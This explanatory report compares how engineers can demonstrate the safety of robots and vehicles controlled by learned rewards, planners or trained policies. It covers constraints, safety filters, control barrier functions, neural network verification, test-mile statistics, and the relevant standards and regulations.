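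The researchers ran the fitted rewards on physical robots, but they had told participants what to prefer so that they could check the result. The study tests whether a few answers are enough to recover an assigned preference. It doesn't test whether a robot can keep up with a family whose preferences change, and none of the other studies here followed a household over time either.

With a trained policy, the same request usually means training it again. Wang and colleagues' full run took 26 hours on one graphics card, and the shorter runs for their experiments would have taken about eight. Retraining can also produce the opposite of what the owner asked for, as happened with their distance penalty, so someone would have to test the new policy before it went back into the home. A policy that takes priorities as inputs, like the one described earlier, doesn't need retraining if the owner's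 request is among those priorities.

A planner's flexibility depends on the form of its reward. If an owner wants the robot to stay away from a sleeping dog and the reward has no term for dogs, changing the weights won't help. HALO's reward is a network that scores images, so it has no separate weight for distance to people. To change how far the robot stays from people, engineers would need to collect new labels and retrain the reward, even if they used it only in a planner.

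An arm that chooses between a policy's proposals is also limited by what the policy proposes. Suppose a household wants the arm to carry cups by the handle, and 5% of the policy's proposals do this. The chance of at least one such grasp among 16 independent proposals is 56%, so a new verifier could often satisfy the request. If only one proposal in a thousand uses the handle, the chance falls to 1.6%, and the arm needs new demonstrations or more training.

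## How can the safety of each approach be shown?

Before a robot works among people, its developers have to convince someone such as a regulator, an insurer or the building's manager that it is safe enough. They increasingly do this with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600 is the same organisation's standard for autonomous products.

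For the corridor robot, the argument would start with the hazards. The robot could hit someone, trap them against a wall or block a fire exit. The developers would then state the conditions of use, such as dry, level floors and speeds below one metre per second. For each hazard, they would need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable under those conditions. They would also need a plan for after release, such as recording every near miss and emergency stop and withdrawing the robot if these become too frequent.

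Safety is harder to show with a learned reward because the reward contains no explicit rule for how far the robot must stay from people. The evidence has to come instead from constraints inside a planner, safeguards that run alongside the robot's main controller, proofs about neural networks, or tests.

### Constraints inside a planner

A planner can treat some requirements as hard constraints and reject any plan that breaks one, however high the plan's learned score. A wrong reward can still make the robot choose a bad plan from those permitted, but not a forbidden one.

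This works only while a permitted plan exists. A robot that drives quickly towards a blind corner may have a permitted three-second plan now and none a second later, because it can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore want recursive feasibility, which means that a planner with a permitted plan now will have one at every later step. They usually get it by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, made up of states in which the robot can remain without breaking a constraint. For the corridor robot, these could be states in which it is standing still, clear of walls and people.

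*Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) gives the usual proof, which goes like this:

1. The current plan meets all the constraints and ends in the terminal set.
2. The robot executes the first action and arrives where the plan predicted.
3. The remaining actions still meet the constraints.
4. One more safe action at the end, such as "stay stopped", turns them into a complete new plan.

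The reward doesn't appear in this proof, so the proof remains valid when engineers replace the reward. The robot can also fall back on the shifted old plan if the optimiser finds nothing better before the deadline.

The second step is the weak point. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, recursive feasibility assumes that the prediction model and the incoming information match the real robot and its sensors. On a wet floor the robot slides past its predicted position, and a person may step out of a doorway into space that the plan treated as free.

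Engineers can allow for a known range of errors by adding clearance. The worn wheel described earlier pulls the corridor robot 2 cm off course at every step, or 30 cm over a three-second plan. If the error could go either way, the planner would need 30 cm of extra room on each side. That would use 60 of the 90 cm left over when the robot meets someone in a two-metre corridor. Methods that take later corrections into account need less clearance.

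Terminal sets are also hard to find. Standing still is a reasonable choice for a slow indoor robot, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) calls suitable sets extremely challenging to compute for nonlinear systems in general. Engineers can approximate them numerically, but according to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), an approximate set generally lacks the property the proof needs, because it can contain states from which every action leads out of it.

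A common way round this is to soften the constraint, so that the planner may break it but incurs a penalty. The robot then always has a plan, but the constraint is no longer guaranteed to hold. Safety also depends on the learned reward again. Suppose coming 3 cm too close to a person carries a penalty of 3 points and gains 2 points of learned reward through faster progress. The planner keeps its distance. If a new round of labelling doubles all the learned scores, the gain rises to 4 points and the planner comes too close, even though the penalty is unchanged.

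MPPI and the cross-entropy method can average two permitted plans into a forbidden one, so these planners also have to check the plan they are about to execute and keep a permitted one in reserve.

Reinforcement learning offers nothing equivalent on its own. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) list the guarantees that come with each method, and for RL without a dynamics model the entry is "none intrinsic". Training can limit the expected total of a safety cost c:

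average of [c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

If c counts collisions and d is 0.01, a policy that collides once in a hundred episodes satisfies the limit.

Engineers can also put a planner underneath the policy. In *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control* (2026), a paper on Formula 1 race strategy, a trained policy makes the discrete choices and an MPC layer handles all the constraints, so the policy affects only performance.

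### Protection that runs alongside

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Schoellig and colleagues stress that such filters are independent of the controller, so the same filter can protect a planner or a policy.

The simplest filter for a car compares the free distance ahead with the stopping distance:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car covers 7 metres before the brakes act and 19.6 metres while braking, or 26.6 metres in total. If the nearest obstacle is 40 metres away, the filter lets the car continue. Once the free distance falls to 26.6 metres, the filter applies the brakes.

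The result is only as reliable as the assumed numbers. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 39.7 metres to stop. A filter that still assumes 5 m/s² would brake 13 metres too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 32 km/h.

**Control barrier functions** make the intervention gentler. A barrier function b measures how much safety margin remains, and it falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, every action must satisfy

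b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α(b(current state))

The function α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. If α(b) is 0.1·b, the robot may lose at most a tenth of the remaining margin per step, so the margin never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the planner or policy proposed.

For the car, b can be the free distance minus the stopping distance. With 36.6 metres free, the margin is 10 metres, and a tenth of a second later it must still be at least 9 metres. At constant speed it would shrink to 8.6 metres, so the filter makes the car brake at about 1.2 m/s². This calculation treats the half-second delay as a reserve and assumes the brakes act at once. The simple check would have let the car continue at full speed for another 10 metres and then brake hard.

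A poor choice of b can leave the filter unable to enforce the inequality, even with unlimited force. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a case in which this happens because the command has no immediate effect on the measured quantity. A b that measures only distance has this problem, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. Including the stopping distance in b solves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers applications from car safety systems to a robot walking across stepping stones, but Schoellig and colleagues note that valid barrier functions are generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

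The two main alternatives are reachability analysis and predictive safety filters. Reachability analysis uses a grid to calculate in advance every state from which the robot can stay safe. With 50 values per variable, the grid has 125,000 points for three variables and 15.6 billion for six, so the method suits only systems with few variables. A predictive safety filter avoids the grid by planning while the robot moves. It looks for a plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a small terminal set. Shielding, a simpler version, simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup manoeuvre. If the backup would fail at that point, the robot performs it now instead of the proposed action. The braking test in DriveIRL works in much the same way.

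**Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS)**, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, extends the braking check to moving traffic. It asks how much distance a car needs if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, t is the reaction time, and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The car behind then brakes at b or harder, and the vehicle ahead brakes at B at most. If both drive at 14 m/s, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², the car behind needs a gap of 17.5 metres. If engineers assume that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 13.4 metres.

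RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility. A car that follows them shouldn't cause a collision as long as the assumptions hold, although another driver can still run into it.

**A backup controller** is useful when no small correction is enough. A monitor watches the main controller and switches to a simple, thoroughly tested backup before the robot leaves its safe limits. A drone's backup, for example, might slow the drone and land it. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance, and the industry standard ASTM F3269 describes it for aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way. The main controller can be an unverified network because the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup. The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed, which again requires assumptions about braking, wind and delay.

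These filters protect only against the harms their designers encoded. A robot can keep the required braking distance while driving between two people in conversation, and an arm can open the wrong drawer without exceeding any limit on speed or force. Filters also depend on the sensors. If a laser scanner misses a glass wall, the filter will allow a path through it.

A bad reward makes any gap in a safety filter matter much more than it would with a cautious controller. If the reward overrates close passes, a strong planner will keep proposing the closest pass that the filter permits, and so will a policy trained with the filter switched on.

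### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification aims to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given range, which no number of tests can do. Suppose a tiny network sets the corridor robot's speed v from its distance d to a person:

v = max(0, d) − max(0, d − 0.5)

The engineers want to prove that v never exceeds 0.6 m/s for distances between 0 and 1 metre. A verification program can bound each term separately. Over the whole range, the first term is at most 1 and the second at least 0, which proves only that v is at most 1. The program therefore divides the range into ten pieces. Between 0.7 and 0.8 metres, for example, the first term is at most 0.8 and the second at least 0.2, so v is at most 0.6. The limit holds in all ten pieces, and therefore over the whole range.

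Dividing each input's range into ten pieces gives a million combinations for six inputs. The leading programs calculate tighter bounds and divide the problem only where necessary, but large networks with many inputs remain difficult.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the state of the art in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the specified property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks varied greatly in size.

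| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone in two dimensions | 275 | The controller is stable within a given region |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The system meets its constraints and stays in the certified set |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for given ranges of five inputs |
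| Aircraft taxiing, with a network that generates the camera image | 203,000 | The steering stays close to a simple formula |
| Image classifier | 138 million | The label stays correct when pixels of a chosen image change slightly |

The proofs about whole control systems involve the smallest networks, because these proofs must also account for the robot's dynamics. The proof for the image classifier covers a much larger network but establishes a much weaker property. A proof of this kind for a pedestrian detector would cover slight changes to particular photographs, not every pedestrian.

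Some of the robots described earlier have networks of a suitable size. The acrobatic drone's policy has about 20,000 parameters, close to the number in the collision-avoidance networks, although it has more inputs. RoboMonkey's verifier, however, has seven billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

A policy is easier to verify than a planner with a scorer of the same size, because the policy runs its network only once per decision. A sampling planner runs its scorer hundreds of times, often together with a learned dynamics model, and then averages the sampled plans or selects one. A proof about its final choice would have to cover all of these steps. Engineers could still prove useful properties of a small scorer, for example that moving closer to a person never raises the score. The competition includes similar checks on networks that estimate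 the remaining life of aircraft parts.

A proof also requires a precisely defined property, and nobody has a formula for polite or comfortable behaviour. Verification can therefore support claims about speed or distance, but not the claim that the reward reflects what people want.

The verification programs make mistakes too. The one in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another gave 58. The winner gave one. The second-placed program, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, gave none. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues would like every program to eventually produce a proof that others can check.

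### How many miles are enough?

Tests don't require a formula for good behaviour, because people can judge what they see. But they provide little evidence about rare events. If the chance of a failure per mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when p·n reaches 3. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

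3/n

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research institute RAND applied this to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, they would need about 435 million miles.

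TreeIRL's road test covered 268 miles. Even ten times that distance without a crash would show only that crashes happen less than once in about 900 miles. Tests of this length are good for finding problems but can't show that serious accidents are rare.

Developers can count milder events, such as hard braking, which happen often enough to measure, but they then have to argue that fewer of these means fewer deaths. They can also drive millions of miles in simulation, but this helps only if the simulator reproduces the failures that matter, and the racing drone's simulator in Abu Dhabi did not.

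The arithmetic is the same for a planner and a policy, but the practical work of testing them differs. A policy without random sampling gives the same command whenever it receives the same input, so engineers can replay a failure exactly. A sampling planner may choose differently on a second run, and a busy computer may cut its search short, so developers need to record the random numbers and test the planner on the actual onboard computer under a realistic load. But they can test the planner's parts separately, for instance by checking the scorer against rankings of the planner's own proposals.

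### Are planners easier to assure?

The usual safety argument for planners is that their constraints are explicit and their decisions can be inspected. This is a good argument when a planner has hard constraints, an accurate model and a valid terminal set, because the safety guarantee comes from those three things and not from the search or the learned reward. A predictive safety filter can use the same three things to constrain a trained policy's actions, so the policy can have much the same guarantee.

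Many planners with learned rewards don't guarantee safety. Some subtract penalties from the reward instead of enforcing constraints, and others rely on a learned dynamics model whose errors nobody has bounded. Their scorers are also neural networks, whose behaviour in unfamiliar situations is as unknown as a policy's. Replacing a large policy with a planner that uses a large scorer therefore still leaves an unverified network in the system.

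Planners have an advantage after something goes wrong. Developers can use the recorded candidates and scores to find out whether the generator produced no good motion, the model predicted wrongly or the scorer ranked a bad motion above a good one. They can then concentrate on that part when they explain the incident and show that they have fixed the problem. With a policy, they may have to reconstruct the cause from its training. However, a small policy has a predictable computing time, and verification programs may be able to check it.

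### What to check again after a change

If a building's manager asks for the corridor robot to stay further from people, both versions of the robot need new tests, but different parts of the old evidence still apply to each.

| Change | Planner | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| New learned reward | Hard-constraint proofs remain valid. Recheck the scorer, search strength and soft penalties, and repeat the behaviour tests | Retrain, then repeat any proofs about the network and all the behaviour tests |
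| New brakes, wheels or load | Update the model, redo the constraint proofs and repeat the tests | Retrain, or show that training covered the change, and repeat the tests |
| New kind of building | Review the hazards, sensors, reward and predictions of people's movements | Review the hazards, sensors, reward and training conditions |

The safety evidence for an independent filter remains valid when the reward or policy changes, as long as the filter's assumptions still hold. New brakes would invalidate those assumptions for both planners and trained policies.

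Testing only the behaviour that developers meant to change is risky. For example, the distance penalty that Wang and colleagues tried made their navigation policy hit pedestrians more often. A planner's behaviour can also change unexpectedly, because a new reward may lead the search to trajectories that the old one never favoured.

Road miles are the most expensive evidence to replace when the software changes. Strictly, the 275 million miles apply to one version of the software under one set of conditions. Developers who want to count miles from an older version have to argue that the change could not have made serious accidents more likely. This is easier to argue when a planner's weights change slightly and its filter stays the same than when a policy has new values in every layer, but even then the argument needs evidence.

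### Standards and regulation

For road vehicles, the most relevant standard for a wrong reward is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards caused by a function's inadequate specification or performance, even when nothing has broken. A planner that computes correctly but overrates a dangerous pass has this kind of problem. The standard covers design, verification, validation and activities during operation. ISO listed a revision as a working draft in July 2026.

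ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI components. Developers following it build an assurance argument for their own project, because the field is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed general requirements. One section covers retraining, including new validation and approval before the system returns to use, and another covers re-evaluating the argument periodically. The document isn't limited to particular AI methods, so it applies to a learned scorer as well as a policy. ISO has marked it for revision too.

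UL 4600 covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, including lightweight drones. The third edition, from March 2023, was still the latest in June 2026. Developers assess their own safety case, and an independent assessor reviews it. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology. According to its scope, its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

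Regulators have begun to ask for the same kind of argument. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two sets of rules, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the technical regulation requires from manufacturers:

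- a safety management system,
- virtual, track and real-world tests,
- a safety case for the entire driving task,
- monitoring and reporting after release.

The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance threshold. A manufacturer therefore has to argue why its evidence is sufficient, and can't satisfy the rules with a high benchmark score alone.

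Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. In the United States, the road safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance* gives 31 July 2027 as the planned end of the comment period.

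Indoor robots fall under ISO 13482, which covers service robots in homes and businesses but not industrial or medical ones. In June 2026 the 2014 edition still applied, and its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. A developer could use it to support a limit on speed or force, but would need other evidence that the robot is considerate.

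For aircraft, ASTM F3269 gives the most direct route to showing safety with a learned controller, because its run-time assurance approach doesn't require a proof about the controller itself. Its 2021 edition widened the scope from drones to aircraft in general. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists or works with a human. It covers models that stop learning before release, and leaves reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems for later. A drone that flies on its own with a policy trained by reinforcement learning is outside this guidance, so its developers would have to rely much more on a monitor and a backup controller. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.
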